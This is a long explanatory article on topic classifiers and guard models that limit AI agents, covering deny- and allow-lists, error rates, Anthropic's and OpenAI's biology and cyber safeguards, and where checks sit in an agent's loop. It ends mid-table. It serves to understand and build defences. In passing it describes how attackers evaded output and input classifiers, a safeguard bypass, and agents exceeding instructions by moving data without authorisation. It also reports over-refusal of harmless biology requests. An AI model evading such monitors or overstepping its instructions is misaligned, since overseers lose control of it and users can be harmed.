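# Topic classifiers as the outer limit on what an AI agent may do

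## What a topic limit is and what it can see

A topic classifier is a model that decides whether a piece of text is about a given subject, such as biology, politics or a company's billing. A topic limit is a rule that acts on that decision. If the text is about a barred subject, or falls outside a permitted one, the system blocks it, passes it to a weaker model or sends it on for closer examination. Companies first put these limits on chatbots and now also put them on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account.

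A topic limit sits outside the model it governs. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, separates measures that alter a model's parameters from "system-level" measures, which monitor, filter or restrict the model's inputs and outputs. A topic limit is system-level, so an operator can add one to a model that somebody else trained and change it without retraining that model. But the classifier can use only the text that the operator routes to it.

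### The agent's loop

A hypothetical but ordinary billing assistant at a software company has four tools, which let it read invoices, look up customers, send email and issue refunds. When a customer writes that the company charged her twice in March, the assistant works through a loop.

1. Instruction: the model receives the company's standing instructions together with the customer's message.
2. Reasoning: the model writes out, usually where the customer cannot see it, what it should do first.
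3. Tool call: the model writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, here the customer lookup and her email address. Ordinary software carries the request out.
4. Tool result: the software returns the customer's record and adds it to the text in front of the model.
5. Next step: the model reads the longer text and either calls another tool (the two invoices, then the refund, then a confirming email) or stops.

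Nearly everything in this loop passes through the system as text, so a text classifier can examine it. But the text comes from different sources. The customer wrote the complaint, the model wrote the tool calls, and someone who may never have dealt with the assistant wrote the invoice. An agent that browses takes in an even larger share of text from outside. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists user input, the internet and a terminal as what OpenAI's agent can observe. A classifier that reads only the user's messages misses most of what steers such an agent.

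Deployed systems differ considerably in how much of the agent's loop their classifiers can see. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent describes checks on all of the agent's traffic that scan user messages, external tool calls and the final output. Anthropic's classifiers review more, covering everything the model reads, including memory, search results, files and content from connected services. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that a block can therefore come from words the user never typed. Reviewing more text helps a classifier catch more, but also gives it more chances to make mistakes. For example, an invoice from a laboratory supplier could bring biology into a conversation that is otherwise entirely about money.

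### Barred subjects and permitted ones

A deny-list bars named subjects and permits the rest. ChatGPT agent uses a softer version, in which content about biology gets a further check rather than an automatic refusal. OpenAI treated the agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A fast topical classifier checks whether content in the agent's traffic relates to biology. If it does, a second, slower model judges whether the user may see it.

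Anthropic took a blunter approach in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with a rule that sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. OpenAI appears to have kept and extended its own approach. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity as well as in biology and chemistry. The security vendor NeuralTrust describes a fast topical classifier for GPT-5.6 that flags content on either cybersecurity or biology.

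An allow-list permits named subjects and bars everything else. NVIDIA's *Restrict Topics with Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM*, a developer tutorial, confines a customer service assistant to its company's affairs. The assistant answers a question about how to cancel a subscription, but if a customer asks which party to vote for, it returns a stock refusal and the main model never produces a reply. Most of the tutorial's guidelines prohibit particular subjects (politics, religion, other companies' products), but one bars the assistant from answering any enquiry unrelated to company policies, which makes the whole set an allow-list. The guidelines explicitly exempt small talk, since a strict reading of that rule would otherwise bar even a greeting.

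In practice, a deny-list lets through subjects nobody thought of, while an allow-list stops them. An allow-list doesn't work for a general assistant, which is meant to handle almost any subject, so the operator has to name the dangerous ones instead. The billing assistant's job can be described in a sentence, so naming the job is much easier than naming every subject outside it.

Some products offer only one of the two forms. In Amazon Bedrock, the cloud service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers language models, AWS's *GuardrailTopicConfig* lists DENY as the only valid topic type. A developer can't get around this by denying "everything except billing", because AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* rules out defining a topic by exception. Its example of a denied topic is investment advice, which a bank might want its assistant to avoid.

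### Subject, harm and effect

A topic classifier identifies only what a text is about, not whether the text is harmful or what an agent's action will change in the world. People who discuss these filters often confuse these three questions.

Requests about a single subject, such as biology, can differ greatly in how harmful they are. OpenAI's taxonomy for ChatGPT agent distinguishes general scientific explanation, high-risk dual-use work (useful for both legitimate and harmful ends) and assistance with weapons. Because all three are biology, a topic classifier that works perfectly flags a school pupil's question about cells along with a request for help with a biological weapon. The second model has to tell them apart.

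That second model is a guard model, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs, usually for harm. OpenAI has also released guard models that anyone can download. They label content against a written policy, which can cover anything the operator chooses. This is harder than identifying a topic. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model got every label right on 46.3% of test items when it had to apply several policies at once. The best system in the comparison, an internal one, reached 52.2%. Although a single wrong label failed the whole item, these scores are still too low to rely on for a hard boundary. The models are also slow. OpenAI says it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its internal version checks, an arrangement similar to the one in ChatGPT agent.

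An action's effect is even harder for a topic classifier to detect, because the text may contain no trace of it. A refund call consists of an invoice number, an amount and perhaps an account. It is plainly about billing and nothing in it sounds harmful, but whether the money goes to the right person depends on facts in the company's records. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists dangers of this kind for agents working in browsers and offices: unauthorized transactions, data loss, excessive access and circumvention of controls. None of these is a topic, so the card's tests of agents score the safety of the actions taken as well as the final response.

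An older chatbot failure is another example. A Chevrolet dealer's bot agreed to sell a car for $1. A topic limit would most likely not have flagged this, because the bot was meant to sell cars. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024), a paper on keeping chatbots to their assigned subject, rightly says that confining chatbots to a task is hard in practice, but it cites this incident as evidence even though the bot was on topic.

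### Counting the errors

Most classifiers give each text a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system treats the text as on the subject. Any threshold can lead to two kinds of mistake. For example, if a biology classifier is run on 1,000 messages, of which 100 are about biology, it can miss some of those 100 and wrongly flag some of the other 900.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
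|---|---|---|---|
| About biology | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Not about biology | 34 | 866 | 900 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of on-subject messages that the classifier flags, here 96 out of 100 (96%). Precision is the share of flagged messages that are on-subject, here 96 out of 130 (about 74%). The false positive rate is the share of off-subject messages that are wrongly flagged, here 34 out of 900 (just under 4%). Lowering the threshold catches some of the four missed messages but also wrongly flags more off-subject ones.

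The counts are invented, but the recall and precision match what OpenAI reported for ChatGPT agent's topical classifier, 0.960 and 0.737. OpenAI chose its threshold to give a recall of at least 0.95 and accepted that the safeguards would sometimes block safe uses. It tested the classifier on text meant to resemble real traffic, with machine-made labels for what counted as biology, so the 96% measures agreement with labels that a biologist might have assigned differently. Biology experts labelled the examples for the second model, which judges harm, and its recall was 0.838 and its precision 0.647. Those examples were deliberately hard, so the gap between the two models' scores overstates how much harder the second job is, though it probably is harder.

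Precision depends on how common the subject is. If the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, receives 1,000 messages of which only 10 concern biology, it catches nine or ten of them and wrongly flags about 37 others. Its precision drops from 74% to roughly 20%. A precision figure from one company's traffic is therefore a poor guide to another's unless the subject is equally common in both. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better, provided the messages are similar.

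In all of these figures, a flag also counts as correct if the message is about biology. The 34 false positives in the table are messages that have nothing to do with biology. Most of the 96 messages counted as correct flags could be harmless.

Recall and false positives are calculated the same way for an allow-list, except that the messages to catch are those outside the permitted subject. Recall is the share of these messages that the classifier stops. A false positive is a permitted message that it blocks, such as a customer's real billing question when billing is the permitted subject.

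### How topic filters developed

Topic filters for language models became products in 2023. That year, NVIDIA researchers published NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit with its own small programming language in which developers write rules, or "rails", for a chatbot. Late that year, AWS released Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock in preview. *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock Show AWS Gets Generative AI*, from the analyst firm Futurum Group, reported that users could define denied topics from the start and could apply them to Amazon's agents as well as its plain models.

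In 2024, Sreedhar and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, argued that the usual training sets taught models to be helpful and to avoid toxic content but hardly ever to stay on an assigned subject. They had language models write 1,080 dialogues across nine fields, such as health, banking and travel. Each dialogue had detailed instructions about what the chatbot could and could not discuss. They then inserted "distractors", user messages meant to pull the chatbot off its task. They fine-tuned models on the resulting dialogues and tested them on banking, which they had kept out of the training data.

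Two models from that period, both long superseded, turned away a smaller share of distractors written by human experts than of those written by GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo, with no special training, turned away 74% of GPT-4's distractors and 52.5% of those written by two experts in dialogue systems. A 43-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the dialogues dropped only from 99.8% to 94.9%, but about a fifth of what it turned away in the human test was legitimate. The human test was small, with 100 distractors in a single field.

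Part of the explanation is that people change the subject more smoothly than a language model told to change it. After a chatbot confirms a flight to Miami, a request for a good book is an obvious break, while a question about the best beaches near Miami sounds like the next thing a traveller would say, even though it is still outside the job of booking flights. A second reason, which makes the result harder to interpret, is that the two sets of distractors tended to break different rules. Two thirds of the machine-written distractors broke the rule about permitted subjects, but only a third of the human-written ones did. The rest of the human-written ones mostly broke rules about the order of the conversation or its tone, or touched on expressly forbidden subjects. Some of the fall in performance therefore reflects how well models follow instructions in general and has little to do with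 topic.

NVIDIA now offers a commercial 8-billion-parameter topic control model trained on a version of that dataset. It takes the operator's instructions and the conversation so far as input, and labels the last user message "on-topic" or "off-topic". The wider toolkit now also covers content moderation, personal data and the detection of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), and it screens both inputs and outputs. Bedrock's filter currently takes up to 30 denied topics, each with a definition of at most 200 characters. Developers can apply them to prompts, responses or both, and can either block a match or only record it.

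Both products still reflect their origins in conversation. In NVIDIA's tutorial, the topic check applies only to user input. With the same setup, the billing assistant's topic check would cover the customer's complaint about March but not the invoice.

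## Defining the subject

The error counts above depend on a definition of which messages are about biology. That definition is harder to write than it looks, because whoever writes it has to settle unclear cases. A patient's question about a blood pressure pill could count as biology or as medicine, and an invoice for laboratory glassware might count as neither.

Definitions of a classifier's subject range from a whole field, such as "biology", to a kind of task, such as "designing a virus". A single product can use both broad and narrow definitions. On Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, Anthropic bars a large fraction of dual-use biology, but in AI development it bars only a narrow set of tasks, such as designing specialised AI chips.

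### Whole subjects and kinds of task

A whole subject is easy to define. Labellers need little training to recognise biology, and they will mostly agree. A limit on the whole subject is also harder to evade, because someone who disguises a dangerous experiment as ordinary research has still written about biology. Nobody has to foresee the particular danger, either. But nearly everything the limit blocks is harmless, since most people who ask about biology are students, patients, nurses or researchers.

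Defining the subject by task avoids blocking most of those people. But the classifier must then distinguish texts that share almost all their vocabulary, and the definition covers only the tasks its writers thought of. A determined user can also try to get past the classifier by describing a barred task so that it sounds like a permitted one.

A broad definition does more harm when the classifier is applied to an agent, because one wrong flag can spoil a long piece of work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5 scored zero on every task in AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, in which its safeguards intervened. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks affected, but most people wouldn't expect a limit on biology or hacking to matter in a business workflow.

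### Fable 5's biology limit

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, counting all the barred fields together. Most users therefore seldom met the biology limit, but a working biologist would have met it all the time.

Anthropic chose to block almost all biology in Fable 5 even though it expected this to frustrate legitimate users, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its assessments indicated that the model could give a malicious user capabilities that they couldn't find anywhere else. Working out a finer rule first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, including for people who wanted the model for other purposes.

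Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules for what to block and allow, which it calls a constitution. The new version describes harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on it, and Anthropic retrained the classifier on examples that followed the revised rules. On 7 August it announced that the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and give clinicians more support. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

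It is not entirely clear what the 85% refers to. In August, Anthropic described it as a fall in biology-related fallbacks generally. If so, two months after launch the company was content to allow roughly 85 of every 100 biology requests it had originally blocked. In September, Anthropic described it as a fall in blocks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. On that reading, the number of blocked researchers may hardly have changed. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content, but the August announcement gives no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell how much more harmful text gets through under the narrower definition.

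The limit has changed little since August. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). By October, Anthropic had added drug design to its published list of barred fields. This looks like clearer wording rather than a new ban, because Anthropic had already called Fable 5 unsuitable for drug development in its August announcement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the newest version as still having strong biology safeguards.

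Molecular design is still off limits for Fable 5.2, whose safeguards intervene on such tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* therefore reports a protein design score only for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. Opus 5.5, from the family that Anthropic uses for fallbacks, scored 82.6% with its own safeguards off. Because the gap is so small, passing a protein design request to the weaker model adds little protection unless that model has its own limit, so an operator may need to write a definition for the fallback model as well.

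By September, biology was also among the categories in which Anthropic reported its lowest false positive rates. Many biologists could still be frustrated, because a vaccine researcher's request that falls back to Opus counts as a correct flag.

### Sorting cybersecurity by task

Anthropic has published a more explicit definition for cybersecurity. Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) that it appeared after Fable 5 returned to service around the start of July, following a June bypass that had prompted US export controls. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories rather than trying to block the whole field, because defenders need much of the same help as attackers.

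| Category | What belongs in it | Examples | What Fable 5's classifier should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Work that helps attackers far more than defenders | Ransomware, sabotage of a water supply, denial of service | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Professional security work that imitates an attack | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
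| Low-risk dual use | Work that leans towards defence | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Everyday IT and defensive work | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying for a certificate | Allow it |

Malware appears at both ends of this table. Writing or improving it is a prohibited use, while taking it apart to see how it works is a benign one. A classifier that recognised only the subject "malware" would treat analysts and criminals the same way. The categories depend on what the user wants done, and then on how much harm that work tends to cause. Defenders regularly use techniques for evading detection, for instance, but Anthropic prohibits help with them because they are common in real attacks and can do a lot of damage.

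One line in the scheme depends on what other AI models can do. Anthropic originally wanted to let Fable 5 find software flaws that other widely available models could also find, and to block searches for flaws that they couldn't. No classifier can make that distinction from the text of a request alone, and the line moves whenever a competitor's model improves. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks gives a hypothetical example involving Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model tricked into finding the flaw before then would have given an attacker something new, but finding it today adds nothing because every scanner already detects it.

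Anthropic has since moved this line. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, but still sends penetration testing, exploit generation and the scanning of compiled programs to an Opus model. Anthropic said users of Claude Code, its programming agent, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards, partly because of this change. So some of the reduction came from redefining the subject rather than classifying it more accurately. Comparing error rates between two versions of a limit can mislead if they define the subject differently.

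OpenAI's three biology levels for ChatGPT agent (general explanation, high-risk dual use and assistance with weapons) also sort requests by task and likely harm. Only the slower second model applies these levels, so a harmless request that fits the first classifier's broad definition gets a second check rather than a refusal.

Anthropic narrowed a broad block after launch, whereas OpenAI was using both definitions at once in July 2025. Both companies have come to base the final decision less on the subject and more on the task and its likely harm. This blocks fewer harmless users, but it makes the topic classifier much like a guard model, with the labelling difficulties that OpenAI found in its own guard models.

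### Who is asking

Even a careful definition by task runs into a problem with dual-use work, because two people could send identical requests with opposite aims. Anthropic gives two examples of how closely beneficial research can resemble harmful work. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash.

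Cybersecurity has the same problem. A penetration tester and a criminal hacker do much the same things, but the tester has the network owner's permission. According to Anthropic, what matters is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A user can claim to have authorisation, but the classifier cannot check the claim.

Under verified-access programmes, a developer vets users outside the conversation and loosens safeguards for those it accepts. By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers after manually checking whether their organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information. Anthropic now runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. Accepted organisations can use Mythos models, or certain other Claude models, with looser safeguards in their own field. In the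 life sciences programme, all other safeguards stay in place.

These programmes make a broad public limit easier to defend, since a blocked vaccine laboratory has somewhere to go. They leave several difficulties:

- Anthropic verifies a person or an organisation, but permission usually belongs to a particular job. A vetted security firm may have permission to test its client's network and none to test a competitor's, and the two requests can look identical.
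- A dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password inherits the organisation's access. Anthropic was paying outside firms in 2025 to look for leaked credentials, among other things. For its Mythos models, Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse, although some customers are exempt.
- Plenty of legitimate users will not qualify or will not apply. Mythos 5.1 was at first open only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic had expanded both programmes by November, but a student or an independent researcher may still find it hard to show the credentials that a company can.

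Verification covers the account that runs an agent, but much of the text the agent reads comes from strangers. For example, vetting a laboratory does not establish who wrote a web page that its agent opens.

### Testing where the line falls

A definition can fail by letting dangerous requests through or by blocking harmless ones. A test of only one failure is easy to pass, because blocking all biology questions would stop every dangerous one and blocking none would permit every harmless one. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that measures both failures. The paper is from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also tests AI models before their release.

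Fifteen experts with doctoral-level knowledge wrote 542 prompts by hand and validated them by consensus over three rounds. A model should refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts for everyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which a model should refuse for the general public but permit for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless and a model should answer them, though some deliberately come close to dangerous topics.

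SecureBio ran the test on 52 models from ten developers, released between 2022 and 2026. The models refused anywhere from under 10% to almost 100% of the 398 dangerous and dual-use prompts, and the best model with downloadable weights refused less than half. The models differed much less on the 144 harmless prompts. Many answered all of them, and the lowest scorer answered 75%. So over-refusal was the smaller problem for most of these models. A limit on all of biology, like Fable 5's at launch, would block nearly all of the harmless prompts.

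A later result shows why the two scores should be read together. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model answered 99% of the safe prompts, so a user would hardly notice any over-blocking. But the model refused only 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

The models that refused the most dangerous prompts tended to answer fewer harmless ones. But the harmless prompts they refused were mostly close to the line between harmless and dangerous, so SecureBio concluded that a clearer definition would remove much of the trade-off. Results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro give this some support. Its refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% within three months, after Google added API-level refusals, and it answered as many harmless prompts as before. In the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse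 dangerous prompts, so a score from one month may not hold the next.

Other lines than SecureBio's are defensible, however. A developer that deliberately blocks requests near the boundary as a safety margin will score lower on the harmless set. The benchmark's prompts are also all in English, and it doesn't yet test resistance to jailbreaks. It measures how well a model sorts plain questions, which is only part of what an agent's topic limit has to do.

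SecureBio also found "stark" gaps between sub-topics, though its announcement gives no figures for them. An overall score can hide such a gap. If 40 of the 398 prompts covered one sub-topic, a model could answer all of them, refuse the rest and still score 90%. A malicious user needs only that one unguarded sub-topic. An operator should therefore divide the definition into sub-topics and check the result for each, using enough examples to make it meaningful.

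### Writing the definition down

A procedure based on the published schemes also works for much more modest limits. For the billing assistant, whose allow-list permits only billing, it could go as follows.

1. State the purpose. The company wants the assistant to settle questions about payment and not to give advice or make promises about anything else. A purpose helps when the examples run out.
2. List included cases. These are charges, invoices, refunds, payment methods and renewal dates, preferably in the words of real customers, who may write "you took my money twice" and never mention billing.
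3. List excluded cases, especially the near neighbours. A question about how to use the software is outside billing, and so is a request for tax advice. It also helps to name matters that belong to a different safeguard. Anthropic leaves fraud, cheating in games and web scraping out of its cyber classifiers, and separate classifiers handle some of the activities on that list.
4. Decide the borderline cases and give a reason for each. A customer who wants a refund because the software crashed is inside, since the assistant can handle the refund even if it can't explain the crash. A customer who asks whether she can deduct an invoice from her taxes is outside, since a wrong answer could cost her money. With the reasons in front of them, labellers can decide cases that nobody listed.
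5. Have at least two people label the same messages separately, then compare the results. They should know the field well enough to apply the rules, which for billing means experienced support staff and for virology means virologists.

The last step often shows that a definition is vaguer than its writers believed. Suppose two labellers read the same 200 messages. They agree that 160 are inside the permitted subject and 20 are outside. They disagree on the other 20, and each calls a different ten of those outside. Their overall agreement is 90%, which sounds good.

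Much of that agreement would arise by chance, however, because most messages are plainly about billing. Each labeller put 85% of the messages inside and 15% outside. Two people who guessed at those rates would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of messages. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

(0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

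A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.61 leaves considerable room for improvement. If the first labeller's verdicts are correct, the second labeller found only 20 of the 30 messages that were outside the subject, a recall of 67%. It makes little sense to demand 95% recall from a classifier when two careful people working from the same rules fall well short of that.

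The 20 disputed messages are the most useful result of the exercise. If most of them concern price rises, which one labeller treats as billing and the other as sales, a single new rule will settle those, and the labellers can try again on fresh messages. SecureBio used three rounds of consensus for a similar purpose with its prompts. Such a definition, written out with reasons, will run to several pages, but Bedrock allows only 200 characters for a denied topic. An operator limited to such a short field can still use the long version to label test messages and find out how much the short one leaves out.

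## Building the classifier and placing it in the agent's loop

Once an operator has a written definition, they need to turn it into a program that applies it to every message. The four common kinds of classifier differ mainly in how the operator gives them the definition, which also determines how easily the operator can change it later.

### Four kinds of classifier

Embedding similarity is the simplest method. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The billing assistant's operator could embed a few dozen real billing questions and compare each new message with them, usually by the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. If the best match scores above a threshold, the message counts as billing. Adding an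 example takes seconds, but the method is imprecise near the edge of a topic. "Can I claim this invoice back from you?" and "Can I claim this invoice back on my taxes?" will probably get similar scores because they share most of their words, although the definition excludes the tax question.

A developer can instead fine-tune a small language model on texts labelled as on or off the subject. The resulting classifier scores a new text in one quick pass. Changing the definition of the subject requires relabelling examples and training again. This approach takes more work, but it can be more accurate. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard models.

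The gpt-oss-safeguard models are another kind of classifier. They are language models that read a written policy and reason about the case before giving a label. The operator can change the definition by editing the policy, and the billing assistant's several pages of rules could be used as they stand. But the reasoning is slow, so OpenAI sometimes runs its internal version asynchronously, letting the conversation continue while the model judges it. A larger model helps only a little. On OpenAI's test with several policies at once, the 20-billion-parameter version scored less than three percentage points below the 120-billion-parameter version. The written reasoning is also a poor audit trail, since it can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, as OpenAI warns.

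An activation classifier doesn't read the text at all. As the main model processes each token (a word or part of one), it computes large arrays of internal numbers called activations, and the classifier looks for patterns in them. The simplest version, a linear probe, is a weighted sum:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w holds one learned weight for each of them, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe needs about 21,000 times less computation because it reuses activations the main model has already computed. But a probe requires access to the model's internals, which a company that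 rents a model over the internet doesn't normally have. A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model.

| Kind | Cost of each check | How to change the definition | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Very low | Add or remove examples | Crude near the boundary |
| Small fine-tuned model | Low | Relabel and retrain | Needs many labelled examples |
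| Language model with a written policy | High | Edit the policy | Slow |
| Activation classifier | Almost nothing | Relabel and retrain for each main model | Needs access to the model's internals |

A policy-reading model is a sensible starting point for a modest limit like the billing assistant's, because the definition will change often in the first weeks. After people have corrected the model's verdicts, the operator can use them to train a faster classifier.

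### How Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers

Few operators have tens of thousands of labelled examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic had language models write such examples. The resulting classifiers are guard models, since they separate harmful from harmless text within a field such as chemistry, but the same steps could produce a topic classifier.

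1. Write the rules. A constitution, like the later one for Fable 5's biology limit, lists restricted and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes common medications and high-school chemistry. The permitted list matters because without it the classifier blocks too much.
2. Generate examples. A model without the usual training to refuse writes queries covering every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
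3. Augment them. Software translates and paraphrases the examples, varies the instructions around them and applies known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier meets the same content in many forms.
4. Generate attacks. A language model receives descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones, including some that run over several turns.
5. Add ordinary text. A pool of harmless queries and answers, which contractors supplied, teaches the classifier what most traffic looks like.
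6. Train two classifiers, one for the input and one for the output.

The input classifier reads the whole prompt and classifies it before the main model answers. Output classification is harder because users expect to see the answer appear word by word, so the classifier has to score the text at every token instead of once at the end. In training, each example has a single label for the complete text, and the classifier learns to predict that label from every unfinished portion of it. By the later stages of training, its prediction at any point is the highest score it has given so far. This matches how the system uses the scores, since it stops an answer as soon as one of them crosses the threshold. If the threshold is 0.6 and the scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the answer stops at the third token, and a low fourth score would make no difference.

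The software around the classifier matters as well. During Anthropic's tests, a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made it look as if one person had found a universal jailbreak. Testing only the classifier's decisions would miss a fault like that.

Anthropic fine-tuned a later pair of classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Sonnet. This method lets developers add a rule quickly, because they can generate new examples and retrain the classifier without labelling thousands of texts by hand. But a mistake in the rules also spreads through the training data. If the billing constitution leaves out price rises, thousands of examples will leave them out too. Hand-labelled messages, such as the 200 in the billing exercise, are therefore more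 useful for testing this kind of classifier than for training it.

### What Constitutional Classifiers++ changed

Separate input and output classifiers each process only half of the exchange. The sentence "Yes, you can claim the full amount" is about billing if the customer asked for a refund, and about tax if she asked about her tax return. An output classifier given only the answer can't distinguish the two. Attackers exploited this missing context to get harmful answers past Anthropic's output classifier, and they got past the input classifier by scattering a request across a long prompt.

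Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps scoring the answer together with the prompt as the answer is generated. Attackers found serious vulnerabilities in it less than half as often as in the pair, but it took 50% more compute to run. Anthropic then reduced the compute in two steps.

The first step was a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. Because a flag at the first stage only triggers a second look, the first classifier can flag liberally, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Compute use fell by a factor of 5.4. Less than half of the reduction came from the cascade itself, since an updated second-stage classifier alone cut compute use threefold.

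Anthropic then replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe on the main model's activations. Two changes to the training made the probe usable on unfinished answers:

- It averages its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.
- It gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. Without this, the opening of a harmful answer, which may be perfectly innocent, would teach the probe to distrust innocent openings.

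In the final system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combined both scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination works better than either one alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The system cost 3.5% as much as the old pair of input and output classifiers. If that pair still added roughly a quarter to the cost of running the main model, as in the 2025 paper, the new system adds less than 1%.

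Cost is therefore no longer a good reason for a model's developer to check only a sample of traffic. A company that builds on somebody else's model benefits from the lower cost only if the developer passes the saving on.

### OpenAI's topic check and second judge

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage detects a subject, while Anthropic's detects harm. In ChatGPT agent, the topic classifier never blocks anything itself. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the second stage is a reasoning model that determines which part of the company's biological threat taxonomy a response falls into, if any.

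In the earlier example, the topic classifier flagged 130 of 1,000 messages. Suppose it costs 1 unit per message and the reasoning model costs 50. Sending every message to the reasoning model would cost 50,000 units. Running the topic classifier on every message and the reasoning model only on the 130 flagged ones would cost 1,000 + 130 × 50 = 7,500 units. The topic classifier would save almost nothing in a biology laboratory, where nearly every message is on the subject.

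The arrangement also makes missing a dangerous message much worse than flagging a harmless one. A mistaken flag usually causes a short delay, but a message the topic classifier misses never reaches the reasoning model, however good that model is. It therefore makes sense to define the first-stage subject broadly. A whole field such as biology suits this stage for the same reasons that make it a poor basis for refusals.

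OpenAI has kept this design and added to it. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the safety measures as largely the same as before. The larger changes came in July 2026 with GPT-5.6, whose two stages also cover cybersecurity. For the two more capable models, Sol and Terra, OpenAI added topic classifiers that work on activations and ran them alongside an updated version of the older kind. A flag from any of them sends the content to the second stage, so the system catches more but also runs more unnecessary checks. The second stage is now a "safety reasoner" similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which blocks high-risk responses and, in both fields, restricts some dual-use help that the main model's training would allow.

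GPT-5.6 also introduced a separate use of activation classifiers for higher-risk cases. If the activations suggest that Sol or Terra may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether the content is harmful, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm from the activation classifier therefore delays the answer without blocking it.

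GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, uses the same two stages and the same pausing system. It adds a monitor for another problem, an agent that goes beyond its user's instructions, for instance by transferring sensitive data without authorisation. This monitor reviews the agent's reasoning, its actions and the conversation. OpenAI then gave two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the safeguards of their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

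### Where a check can sit

An operator can place a check at five points in the agent's loop, and each of them leaves something out.

| Point | In the billing assistant | What a check there misses |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The complaint about March | Subjects that enter later, through an invoice or a web page |
| Tool call | The refund request | The purpose of the call, which its few words seldom reveal, and anything the agent writes without using a tool |
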